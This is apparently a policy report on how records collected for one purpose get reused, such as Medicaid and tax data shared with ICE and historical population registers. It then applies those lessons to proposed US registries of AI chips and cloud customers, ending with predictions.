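In a second order, on 29 December 2025, Judge Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California largely sided with the government. He reasoned that a right to demand data would be meaningless if other agencies could refuse, and that the privacy laws either did not cover this data or allowed disclosure for law enforcement. He let ICE have the immigration status, address, phone number, date of birth and Medicaid number of people in the country unlawfully. He blocked all other sharing because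 the new policies were too vague, leaving unclear even whether ICE could ask for medical details.

Courts could enforce the detailed statutory conditions on disclosing tax records, but the promise to Medicaid patients was only a policy, which the agencies could withdraw once they gave adequate reasons.

### Copies that ICE could not trace

The health department broke the December order on 7 January 2026, when it sent ICE a file on millions of people, including some who were in the country legally. Another file, on refugees in Minnesota, included American citizens. In March the states asked the judge to enforce the order, and on 30 April the government agreed to temporarily stop using the states' data (Law360's *State of California v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*). Chhabria formally paused the sharing in late May.

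In July the Medicaid agency sent the January file to ICE again by mistake, while it was trying to share data from states outside the lawsuit. ICE deleted it, then searched more widely and found that half a dozen users still had copies of the original, according to LAist's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026). An ICE official conceded that it was technically difficult to be sure it had found every version.

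ICE had also passed the data to Palantir, whose ELITE app shows agents the addresses of people they may be able to deport. Palantir said it had purged the file. When the states asked how officials had verified this, the government replied that it had shared the file in a Microsoft Teams chat and then deleted it there. The official said ICE had not used the re-sent file for law enforcement.

The Justice Department asked Chhabria to widen the order to cover most immigrants without permanent status. On 3 September he ruled that ICE could not have the data of people with valid visas (Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*). He was sceptical about giving ICE the data of people with temporary protection from deportation, and told the two sides to agree on terms.

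The order protects only the 22 states that sued. Health advocates sued separately in April 2026, alleging that the government had still not disclosed everything it had shared or would share (National Health Law Program (2026)). In New York, a federal judge refused to stop the health department from sharing other aid recipients' information with homeland security because the nonprofits that sued had not shown irreparable harm (Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info*).

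### Whether people stopped filing

Most of the evidence on tax filing comes from people who prepare returns for immigrants. One preparer in California reported a 7 per cent drop in 2025, while a Milwaukee firm's filings fell by more than half (Latin Times). In 2026 another California preparer said she had lost about a third of her clients, and some had told her they did not want to give an address in case immigration officers came (KERO, *Tax Season 2026*, 2026). A tax adviser in Virginia put her loss at up to 75 per cent.

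Journalists chose these businesses, so the figures cannot be used to estimate a national rate. Some clients may have left the country, lost their jobs or gone to another preparer. Arrests also rose sharply over the same period. In Washington, D.C., Maryland and Virginia, ICE made nearly 20,000 arrests between January 2025 and early March 2026, almost five times as many as in the last full year under President Biden (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)). Many people would probably have avoided the authorities even without the agreement.

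Fear of data sharing can also reduce tax filing before any data is shared. In 2017, early in President Trump's first term, when the IRS was still refusing to share data, tax services in the San Francisco Bay Area reported about 20 per cent fewer people filing with ITINs (New Hampshire Public Radio (2017)). The 2025 agreement gave people more reason for this fear and makes any future assurance from the IRS harder to believe.

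One estimate put the tax revenue lost to the immigration crackdown at up to $479 billion over ten years (Reader Supported News' *Trump's Immigration Crackdown Could Cost Up to $479bn in Lost Taxes*). At the 2022 rate, the taxes reported on ITIN returns would total only about $209 billion over a decade, so the estimate must include other losses, such as payroll taxes, or be based on strong growth.

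### Whether people avoided health care

In the Medicaid case, senior officials from four states and several health care providers described immigrants leaving the programme and avoiding emergency and preventive care. Judge Chhabria found their statements enough to show likely harm to the states, but they came from parties to the lawsuit and their supporters.

A related fear arose from a 2019 rule that let the government refuse a green card to someone it thought likely to depend on public benefits. *The role of nonfinancial factors*, a paper on official forecasts of health coverage, cites a survey in which 9.6 per cent of adults in immigrant families with children said that they or a relative had avoided Medicaid or the children's health programme because of this fear. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of legislation for Congress, now allows for such effects in some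 of its forecasts. The National Health Law Program (2025) also pointed the court to census data showing a steep fall in benefit use by immigrant families.

These findings make it plausible that sharing Medicaid data keeps people away, but they do not show how many. Fear of losing the chance of a green card mostly affects people who hope to get one, but anyone living with an undocumented relative may worry about giving an address. The people who stay away can therefore include citizens and others whom the court order protects.

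Protective state policies have not clearly reversed the effect. *State sanctuary policies and the immigration enforcement activities across US counties* compared Medicaid enrolment from 2011 to 2023, before and after states limited their cooperation with immigration officers. In counties with heavy enforcement, enrolment among people likely to be eligible rose by an estimated 29 per cent, but the margin of error ranged from a 15 per cent fall to a 94 per cent rise.

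## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares the tax and Medicaid records with the five earlier cases. The time until reuse runs from the start of collection, or from an assurance or policy that ruled out the reuse, to the first known reuse.

| Case | Original purpose | Holder | Sorting attribute | Route of reuse | Legal limit | Time until reuse | Harm shown and strength of evidence |
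|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch population register | Local administration and statistics | Municipalities | Religion; ancestry only after the 1941 declarations | Capture, then a new collection | None that bound the occupier | About 90 years (8 months after the invasion) | About 102,000 people murdered. Strong evidence that officials used the addresses, weak on how many deaths this added |
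| German firearm registers | Curbing street violence | Police | None for Jews | Capture | None; the 1931 decree allowed confiscation | Under 7 years | Jews disarmed in 1938. Weak evidence that the lists guided police |
| US census | Statistics | Census Bureau | Race | The Bureau's own offer, then a new law | 1929 act, until Congress lifted it in 1942 | Under 2 years | Faster removal of about 112,000 people. Strong evidence for the tables and for one list of names |
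| Bank customer records | Catching tax evaders and organised crime | Banks; FinCEN holds the reports | Payment patterns, or names from police | New laws; in Canada, an emergency order | Weak in the US; Canadian courts ruled against the freezes afterwards | 16 years to drug cases, 31 to terrorism | About 280 financial products frozen in Canada. Strong evidence for the freezes, mixed for customers refused service |
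| Contact-tracing records | Warning people exposed to COVID-19 | Health authorities, an app operator or users' phones | Presence at a place or near a person | Existing police powers | Promises in Singapore and Western Australia; a statutory ban in Germany | 19 days to about a year | No harm to individuals shown. Strong evidence of police use |
| US tax records | Collecting tax | IRS | None needed; ICE sent its own list | Agreement under an existing statute | Section 6103 and its exceptions | 8 years after a 2017 assurance | 47,289 addresses released. Strong evidence for the release, weak on people who stopped filing |
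| Medicaid records | Running health insurance | States and a federal agency | Immigration status | Agreement under existing statutes | A policy from 2013 or earlier | 12 years or more | Files on millions released. Strong evidence for the release, weak on people who avoided care |

Documents, court findings or official admissions prove the reuse in every case except the German firearm lists. How much the records added to the harm is much less certain. For example, Jewish refugees in the Netherlands died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews, and Seltzer and Anderson think the best explanation is that the refugees avoided registration. But the refugees had already seen Nazi rule and may have gone into hiding sooner, whether or not they had registered.

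A long quiet period is weak evidence that a registry is safe, since the time until reuse in these cases ranges from 19 days to about 90 years. In Rwanda, the Belgian colonial administration used a population register in the 1930s to help fix who counted as Hutu and who as Tutsi. The system continued after independence in 1962, and in 1994 the organisers of the genocide used it to plan and carry out killings. Seltzer and Anderson add that researchers have yet to work out the system's role in detail.

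### How far the patterns hold

Officials often need no new legal power to reuse data. Singapore's police relied on the Criminal Procedure Code, and the IRS and the Medicaid agency relied on old statutes, so no legislature voted before the data was shared. Many other countries had similar powers during the pandemic. The Global Privacy Assembly, a network of privacy regulators, surveyed 32 of its members and observers in August and September 2020. Twelve reported rules or arrangements for sharing health data with law enforcement, according to the GPA COVID-19 Taskforce's *Compendium of Best Practices in Response to COVID-19* (2020). It names seven jurisdictions that relied on existing law and two, Georgia and the Philippines, that had made new rules. The bank records are the main exception, because Congress expanded that system largely through new laws.

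The Census Bureau offered its tables without an order, and officials in Zeeland began listing Jews before they received one. Seltzer and Anderson compared six statistical officials of the period, including Capt, Dedrick and Lentz. They concluded that ideology, patriotism and fear mattered less than career opportunism and professional zeal, though they warn that their cases may not be representative.

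Which field mattered most depended on what the new user wanted to do. Addresses mattered most where the new user wanted to arrest or remove people, as in the Dutch, tax and Medicaid cases. The army's block maps of Japanese American households were a rough substitute for addresses. Canada's banks could freeze an account without knowing where its owner was, and the police in Mainz wanted to know who had been in a restaurant.

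Leaving out the attribute that authorities used to select people protected them less than leaving out their addresses would have. The Dutch cards did not show ancestry, so the Germans made people declare it. Tax returns do not list deportation orders, but ICE already knew whom it was looking for.

Seltzer and Anderson observe that governments in a crisis set legal limits aside by legislation or decree, or ignore them. Among the seven cases, only the census law was lifted outright, in 1942. Canada's cabinet used an emergency statute that had existed since 1988. In the more recent cases, officials usually kept the law but reinterpreted it, as Koblenz prosecutors did in 2022 and the IRS did in 2025. Legislatures sometimes tightened the rules instead, as Singapore's and Western Australia's did in the middle of the pandemic.

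The evidence that records on users' own devices are hard to reuse comes only from the contact-tracing apps. Mevsimler (2023), in *Lessons from the App Store*, reviewed COVID-19 technologies in 34 countries for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, and came across no misuse of apps built on the Apple and Google system. In the 2020 survey, 10 of the 16 Bluetooth apps used that system, so this finding covers a fair number of countries. Storage on devices was not enough by itself to protect the records, because Singapore's police could still demand TraceTogether logs, which officials could link to names. Mevsimler also notes that the Apple and Google system let two companies shape what governments built, to the disadvantage of countries such as France that preferred a central system.

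### Biometric databases in Afghanistan

The Taliban took Kabul in August 2021 and inherited digital records that foreign governments and international bodies had largely paid for. In March 2022 Human Rights Watch's *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans* examined six systems:

- the national identity system, e-Tazkira
- a US military database of suspected threats and of Afghans who worked for Americans
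- an Afghan government database of criminals, soldiers and police
- the army and police payroll
- the intelligence agency's payroll
- the Supreme Court's payroll

The identity system recorded ethnicity, religion, tribal links and profession, along with fingerprints and iris scans. The army and police payroll held about half a million records, each with at least 40 fields, according to Biometric Update's *Greater threats identified for Afghanistan's highly detailed biometric databases*, which cites MIT Technology Review. The payroll also named the tribal elders who had recommended recruits. The Taliban were looking for people who had worked for the old government, and everyone on the payroll had, so no further field was needed to pick them out.

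Accounts differ on which systems the Taliban could search. A UN employee told Human Rights Watch that the Taliban had access to every government system. But ministry staff told a former government adviser that they had lost access to the army and police payroll a week before Kabul fell, and believed the Americans had removed the servers.

Individual accounts suggest that the Taliban made some use of government records. In November 2021 they held a former commander for 12 days, took his fingerprints and scanned his irises. He said they told him they would kill him if they confirmed he had been in the military, but they found no match and released him. A judge who had fled her home learned that the Taliban had gone to her mother's house. She believed the address was recorded only in the Supreme Court's system, though a neighbour or colleague could also have told them.

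Biometrics make it harder to hide because fingerprints can identify people at any checkpoint or government counter, even after they have moved and their recorded address is out of date. Other judges told Human Rights Watch that the Taliban arrested a colleague when he tried to renew his passport, reportedly after his fingerprints identified him. More recently, the EU's asylum agency, the EUAA, reported that police have sometimes refused to register former soldiers' vehicles because the process includes a biometric check that reveals their service.

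Data stored on a device is safe only while the right person has the device. US officers told Human Rights Watch that the Americans' handheld scanners could each store at least several thousand profiles, including which US agency a person worked for. The Taliban reportedly captured some of the scanners. The central payroll may have been safer in this respect, because its operators could remove or disconnect it remotely.

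The Taliban targeted former officials, but it is unclear how much the databases helped. Human Rights Watch documented 47 killings or disappearances of former security force members in the first eleven weeks of Taliban rule. KabulNow (2026) reports that the UN recorded eight killings between April and June 2026, and that the Taliban recently asked mosque imams in Kunar province to list former military personnel. Afghanistan International's *Taliban Tightens Surveillance Of Former Security Personnel In Southern Provinces* (2026) reports that they have compiled similar lists in three southern provinces and phoned people to check where they live. Five years after the takeover, they were still gathering names and addresses by hand. The databases may have given them less than many people feared, or the addresses may have gone out of date.

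### Refugee data that reached Myanmar

In June 2018 Bangladesh and the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, began jointly registering Rohingya refugees, who had fled persecution in Myanmar. Refugees over 12 received a Smart Card, which they needed to get food, health care and other aid. Bangladesh also sent refugees' details to Myanmar so that Myanmar could decide whom to let back. It submitted at least 830,000 names between 2018 and 2021, and Myanmar reportedly accepted about 42,000, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021). From 2019 the submissions included data from the joint registration, such as images of thumbprints.

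It is debatable whether this was function creep, because Bangladesh and Myanmar had agreed before the joint registration began that Bangladesh could use UN data when it checked who might return. The dispute is over what the refugees knew. UNHCR says that its staff asked people whether they agreed to share their data with Myanmar, and that those who refused still got a card. But 23 of the 24 refugees whom Human Rights Watch interviewed said they had thought the registration was only for the card, services and a headcount. One later noticed that the "yes" box on his receipt was ticked, although nobody had asked him. The receipt was in English, which only three of the 24 could read.

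These interviews cannot show how many refugees gave informed consent. Human Rights Watch must have sought out refugees whom Myanmar had accepted for return, because they made up 21 of the 24 interviewed but only about 5 per cent of everyone on the lists. UNHCR said the vast majority had consented, but did not say how many had refused. In a statement covered by Radio Free Asia's *Rights Group*, it said it had clear policies to keep refugees' data safe.

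Those policies were among the limits that failed. Under UNHCR's guidelines, staff should not share information on individual cases with the country a refugee has fled, and its handbook warns against linking registration for aid with registration for return. The agency replied that the second rule did not cover eligibility checks. All 21 refugees hid in other camps because they feared deportation, but by June 2021 Bangladesh had not forced anyone from the camps to return.

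### Why the cases cannot give a rate

Researchers study misused registries far more often than others. Suppose officials have misused 50 of 1,000 registries, and historians write about 40 of those and 10 of the others. Then 80 per cent of the registries historians write about were misused, compared with 5 per cent of all registries. The cases can therefore show how function creep happens, but not how often.

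Undiscovered reuse has the opposite effect. The US Treasury's use of SWIFT messages stayed secret for almost five years, and the Census Bureau's list of 79 names for more than sixty. Seltzer and Anderson count ten documented cases in which officials misused population data in connection with serious human rights abuses, or tried to build systems open to such misuse. Six of the ten relate to the Holocaust, which historians have studied unusually closely. Seltzer and Anderson list many other places that deserve research, such as South Africa under apartheid. They think research will quite likely find little or no role for population data in some of these places, including Latin American countries that rounded up people of Japanese ancestry.

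The pandemic offers the best chance of estimating a rate, because many countries built similar systems at about the same time, under close scrutiny. The 2020 survey's figure of 12 in 32 counts permission to share data with law enforcement, not abuse, and the most common reason for sharing was to enforce quarantine, which is close to the original purpose. Mevsimler's review describes police use of contact-tracing data in Singapore and Germany, a US app that shared location data with an advertising business, and accusations that China used its health codes to stop protests. That makes three countries out of 34, or four with China, which is roughly one in ten. The true share is probably higher, since the review gives these as examples and does not attempt a full count.

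Journalists found more. *Police seize on COVID-19 tech to expand global surveillance* (Burke, Federman and colleagues, 2022) describes hundreds of people in Jerusalem who received a text message in 2021 accusing them of violence at the Al-Aqsa Mosque. Many said they only lived or worked in the area. Such reporting has the same selection problem, because journalists look for abuses. A rate for short-lived health apps would also be a poor guide to population registers that last for generations.

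For those registers, researchers would need a list of every country that had one, including countries where no abuse followed. Thomas Brambor and colleagues have scored 85 states from 1789 onwards on how much information they collected about their populations, according to Broadstreet's *Count me if you can*. Matching such data with records of persecution could show whether states with better registers were more likely to persecute people, but not whether officials used the registers to do so.

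### Which safeguards held

A single serious crime was enough for authorities to break their promises about data use in Singapore and Western Australia, and even the statutory ban in Mainz. Two other statutes, Australia's COVIDSafe law and, in 1980, the US census law, kept records out of ordinary police investigations.

Internal policies at the Medicaid agency and the IRS failed because the government's priorities changed. Judges enforced the conditions in the tax code only after the IRS had released the addresses. The health department broke a court order on Medicaid data.

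War and terrorism put statutes under more pressure. The US census law lasted less than four months after Pearl Harbor. Austin, the earlier census director, had resisted the change but only delayed it. The terrorism-only limit on SWIFT data appears to have held, probably because some of the data was in Europe. Seltzer and Anderson describe a similar arrangement for one sensitive survey, which kept names and answers in separate files and stored the file linking them in a foreign country, beyond the reach of domestic courts.

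Splitting records among many holders protects people less when one authority can give orders to all of them. The Netherlands now deliberately keeps its population registration decentralised, according to Seltzer and Anderson. But it was also decentralised in 1940, and the inspectorate still collected forms from every municipality with Jewish residents. FinCEN can similarly order searches of records held by many American banks.

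The only safeguards that worked against a conqueror were those that kept the information out of reach. Denmark's Jewish community moved its records in time, whereas the attacks on the Dutch records came too late for most of the Jews on the lists. As a precaution, a 1978 French law forbade computer files on people's race, religion or political opinions. But Seltzer and Anderson point out that nobody can be sure which attributes a regime will target, because some have targeted city dwellers or educated people.

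Some Afghans protected themselves by concealing their occupations. A deputy commander registered for his e-Tazkira as a farmer, and five of the six judges whom Human Rights Watch interviewed did not mention that they were judges. They could not do this on their employers' payrolls.

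## What is recorded about AI chips and cloud customers

The United States had no national registry of AI chips in early December 2026. Federal officials held partial records, mainly export licence files and the results of spot checks abroad, and chipmakers, resellers and cloud companies held the rest. Congress was close to passing a bill that would let the Commerce Department record the location and user of every advanced AI chip that American rules allow abroad.

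### Why officials want the records

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have found ways round the rules. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that they took more than 450,000 of these chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The true number is uncertain because researchers have to infer it from just over ten schemes that investigators and journalists have uncovered. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators on 3 December 2026 that computers containing the company's chips were reaching China illegally.

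Smuggling is easy partly because chips change hands so often. American companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad, but foreign factories make them. A chip may then pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, relies on trade data, intelligence, tips and overseas checks to detect smuggled chips.

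Some researchers want chip records for a different reason, to oversee the development of powerful AI. Training a leading model takes thousands of advanced chips, and chips are easier to find and count than software or data. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim, Haydn Belfield and colleagues made this argument in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and discussed an international chip registry as one of several policies.

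Yonadav Shavit described how oversight of AI training might work in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and inspectors would check the snapshots against the developer's record of the training. Inspectors would also have to track who owned the chips, since a developer could otherwise train a model on chips the inspectors did not know about.

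Developers can also rent chips, so *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, 2023) proposes that cloud companies identify customers who rent very large amounts of computing power, much as banks identify people who open accounts.

The American rules in force in December 2026 serve export control. They do not require anyone to report a training run.

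### How the rules measure computing power

Export rules score chips by total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add operations a chip can theoretically perform each second at its peak. The formula multiplies this by two because chipmakers count a multiplication and an addition as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip works with. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts.

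Nvidia's H200 can perform about 495 trillion multiply-and-add operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840. It performs about twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP.

The scores of many chips can be added together. A threshold of 12,000,000 TPP, which the November 2026 rule uses, equals about 758 H200s.

### How a timed signal locates a chip

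Suppose a company runs H200s in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and a trusted server stands across the strait in Singapore. A check might work like this:

1. The server sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature, which shows that this particular chip answered, and measures how long the reply took.

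Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply takes one millisecond, the signal has covered at most 200 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 100 kilometres of the server. A reply through fibre from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds.

A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot make the signal travel faster, so a quick reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply proves much less, because the signal may have taken an indirect cable route or met heavy traffic. The check also fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key, since a machine in Johor could then answer for a chip in Shenzhen. A chip disconnected from the internet cannot answer.

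The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University estimates that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Checks at that accuracy can distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not one building in Johor from another.

CSET researchers also compared timed signals with physical inspections, inspections by post or video, inventory software, and other ways of locating a chip, such as satellite positioning. They judged only timed signals and physical inspections to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals did, although the researchers still recommended inspections for following up suspicious results.

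### The Chip Security Act

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to *Chip Security Act* on wtfvote.us. In June, Huizenga proposed adding similar text to the annual defence bill, printed as the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

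The June text would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips that companies export or move between foreign owners. It covers only chips for data centres, and it does not apply to chips inside the United States. The department could accept any of four kinds of mechanism:

- regular audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site
- regular statements that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company that keeps control of them or from another organisation the department considers reliable
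- timed signals to a trusted server
- any other method that the department decides can show with "significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination

These methods would leave different records. An inventory produces a list of the chips at one address on one day. A statement from an American cloud company might contain only a total and a signature. Timed signals produce an ongoing log of each chip's replies.

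The committee's March text, as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would have required companies to tell BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be. The June text only allows the department to require this. Under either version, companies could keep most of the data themselves and report only the failures.

Another clause in the June text goes much further, stating that the department "may" keep a record of covered chips that includes each one's location and current end user. The department may also require anyone who designs, makes, sells, guards or distributes the exported chips to supply this information. The record would be a true chip registry, although it would exclude chips inside the United States. The text sets no limit on how long the department may keep the entries and does not restrict their use to smuggling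 cases.

Officials outside the Commerce Department could see some of this information. The amendment extends the confidentiality section of the 2018 export control law to these records. That section keeps licensing information from the public unless the Commerce Secretary decides that releasing it is in the national interest, but it lets the agencies that enforce export rules share the information with each other.

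Rehman, a blogger who writes that she has no legal background, thinks the record should be compulsory, partly because it could help verify a future treaty, a use the June text does not mention. She also objects that inspections at regular intervals would give smugglers time to move incriminating equipment.

The June text does not mention workload verification, which means checking what a chip is computing, such as whether it is training a large model. But officials who wanted to check workloads could start from either of two broader clauses. One would require the department to look for ways of verifying whether someone has illegally diverted or "accessed" a chip. The other would let it study, in later reviews, any method it considered appropriate for preventing unauthorised use.

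The text also provides that nothing in it directs the department to require a kill switch, a way to disable a chip remotely. This provision does not forbid the department from requiring one under other powers.

Rocco, of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, writes in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls* that by July Senate leaders planned to include the Chip Security Act and two other bills on chip exports in their version of the defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach all three. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Chip Security Act will probably become law. But as of 4 December negotiators had not released the final text, and the record clause could still change.

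If the president signs the bill in December 2026 with the June deadlines, Commerce will have until December 2027 to issue the final rule. Commerce could waive the requirements if it found that they unduly burdened American competitiveness and conflicted with national security.

Industry and Congress disagreed over whether the mechanisms would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They did not put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

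### Nvidia's tracking software

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software. The company presented this as a measure against smuggling and diversion (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). It gave no start date.

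The software already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it uses server operating data and communication delays to check whether chips are at their authorised locations. Nvidia can therefore build a record of chips in many countries before any law requires one. Faisal adds that the software can track chips for US government audits.

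No statute defines what Nvidia may do with this data. The customer's duty comes from Nvidia's terms of sale, which the company can change without a vote in Congress. A cloud company that objects can in theory buy other chips, but in practice many will have to install the software or lose access to Nvidia's products.

### The January 2026 rule on sales to China

On 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began reviewing exports of some chips to China and Macau case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) limits the change to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, such as the H200.

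An exporter that applies for one of these licences must send BIS two kinds of information about the buyer's customers:

- a description of the buyer's know-your-customer procedures for keeping out forbidden users, such as the Chinese military
- a list of the intended remote users of the chips who are in China, Macau or six other countries, including Russia and Iran, or whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters there

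If the buyer is a Chinese cloud company, most of its customers will be in China, so the list could amount to the company's expected customer list for those chips. Most of the names will be firms, but the rule does not exclude individuals who rent computing power.

The exporter must also describe the site's physical security, have an independent American laboratory test the chips, and show that the computing power sold to China is at most half of that sold to American customers. A buyer that rents out the chips may not give models trained on them to undisclosed users without BIS approval.

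BIS and the other agencies that review licences can see the applications. The rule remains in force, and BIS expected it to add about 100 applications a year. But Faisal reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s, so the rule may now produce few new records about Nvidia's buyers.

### The November 2026 rule on rented computing power

Chinese companies could also avoid the export restrictions by renting chips in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed part of this route with an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the rule.

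*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains when the rule requires a licence. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs one if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Those countries include China.

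Suppose the data centre in Johor rents 500 H200s to a Malaysian games studio and 300 to a start-up in Beijing. The studio belongs to a Kuala Lumpur holding company, which belongs to a firm in Shenzhen. The studio's chips come to 7.9 million TPP and the start-up's to 4.8 million. Neither total reaches the threshold alone, but the combined 12.7 million does, so the chips need a licence. If the studio's ultimate parent were in Tokyo, the chips would not need one under this test.

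The operator has to trace each customer's ownership to the ultimate parent company, note where that parent has its headquarters, and add up the computing power that all such customers use. Customers' addresses are not enough to work this out. The operator may also have to count "linked" data centres together if they share work over a network. Its customer files are thus sorted by the location of the ultimate parent's headquarters, and Morrison Foerster advises operators to review how they check their customers.

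Most of these records stay with the operators. BIS sees them when someone applies for a licence or when it investigates. Data centres that already provided this much computing power to the companies concerned must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, or "face future export restrictions".

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there high. It exempts qualifying buyers with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent, but exporters must report those sales. BIS will therefore learn more about who receives chips in these countries, whether or not the sale needs a licence.

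The rule is binding, although BIS calls it interim. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster says companies may want to comment on the threshold and the method of adding up data centres.

### A House bill and a 2024 proposal

The November rule covers cloud customers only indirectly, through the export or transfer of the chips. The *Remote Access Security Act*, which the U.S. House of Representatives passed on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, would let the Commerce Department regulate remote use directly. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from another location, if the department decides that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy.

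The bill does not require cloud companies to identify their customers or keep records. But a department with power to license remote use could require this in its regulations, and companies would need to know who their customers were to obey any ban. "Foreign person" in export law includes individuals as well as companies, so customers could end up being sorted by nationality. The bill would need the Senate's approval and the president's signature to take effect.

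An earlier proposal came much closer to the bank rules. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American companies renting out computing infrastructure identify their foreign customers and the real owners of foreign accounts. The companies would have recorded:

- names and addresses
- email addresses and telephone numbers
- the means and source of payment
- the internet addresses customers used to reach the service, with the times

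Under the proposal, cloud providers would have had to keep identity records for at least two years after a customer closed the account or last used it. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with malicious cyber activity. The identity records would have included even a customer in Berlin who rented one small server to host a website, because that part of the proposal set no minimum amount of computing power.

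The proposed requirement to check customers' identities was based on an order that President Trump signed in January 2021, the day before his first term ended. The proposed duty to report training runs came from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025. The Biden administration did not make the proposal final before leaving office, so it never bound cloud companies while Biden was president.

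### People, firms and objects

| Measure | Who records what | Who can see it | Mainly about | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act (June text) | Commerce may record exported chips' locations and end users | Commerce and agencies that enforce export rules | Objects, and the firms that hold them | Bill, due to join the defence bill |
| Fleet Intelligence | Cloud companies' servers send Nvidia operating and location data | Nvidia, and the US government in audits | Objects | Company requirement, no start date given |
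| January 2026 rule | Exporters list the buyer's remote users and describe its customer checks | BIS and agencies that review licences | Firms, possibly some people | In force |
| November 2026 rule | Operators need each customer's ultimate parent and use of computing power | Operators, and BIS in licensing or investigations | Firms | In force, interim |
| Remote Access Security Act | No record required by the bill itself | Would depend on later regulations | Foreign people and firms | Passed by the House |
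| 2024 identity proposal | Cloud companies would record foreign customers' identity, payment and internet addresses | Cloud companies, and Commerce through reports and inspections | People and firms | Not made final under Biden |

A chip's serial number and location don't identify anyone, but adding the end user links the chip to a firm. If the firm is small, its record can also be a record of a person. For example, a researcher in Bangkok might rent a few chips through a company she alone owns.

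Of the six measures, only the 2024 proposal would have required identity records on large numbers of private individuals. The Remote Access Security Act could lead to a similar requirement, depending on the regulations. The rules now in force mostly concern firms and reach only those ordinary people who rent computing power or own a firm that does.

To find out who holds a particular chip, an official still has to ask the designer, the server manufacturer, the distributor and the reseller in turn, much as American officials trace a gun. If Congress passes the record clause and Commerce decides to use it, officials could look up a chip abroad in one place, but they would still have to follow the chain of sales to find one inside the United States.

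## What the cases predict for chip registries and cloud customer records

Chip and cloud records resemble bank records more than a population register, because companies hold most of them, officials want them for enforcement, and most entries concern firms. The bank case is therefore the best guide to how officials and companies will treat these records over the next few years. The Dutch and Afghan cases are mainly a warning about records that cover ordinary people.

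The six predictions below cover American chip and cloud records up to the end of 2031. The cases cannot give a rate of misuse, so the probabilities are rough judgements.

| Prediction | Probability | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| An agency that does not enforce export rules obtains the records under a power it already has | 90% | An independent audit of requests that finds no such case |
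| Cloud companies refuse customers they could lawfully serve, because of who owns them | 90% | A survey showing that Chinese-owned firms below the threshold meet no more refusals than other firms |
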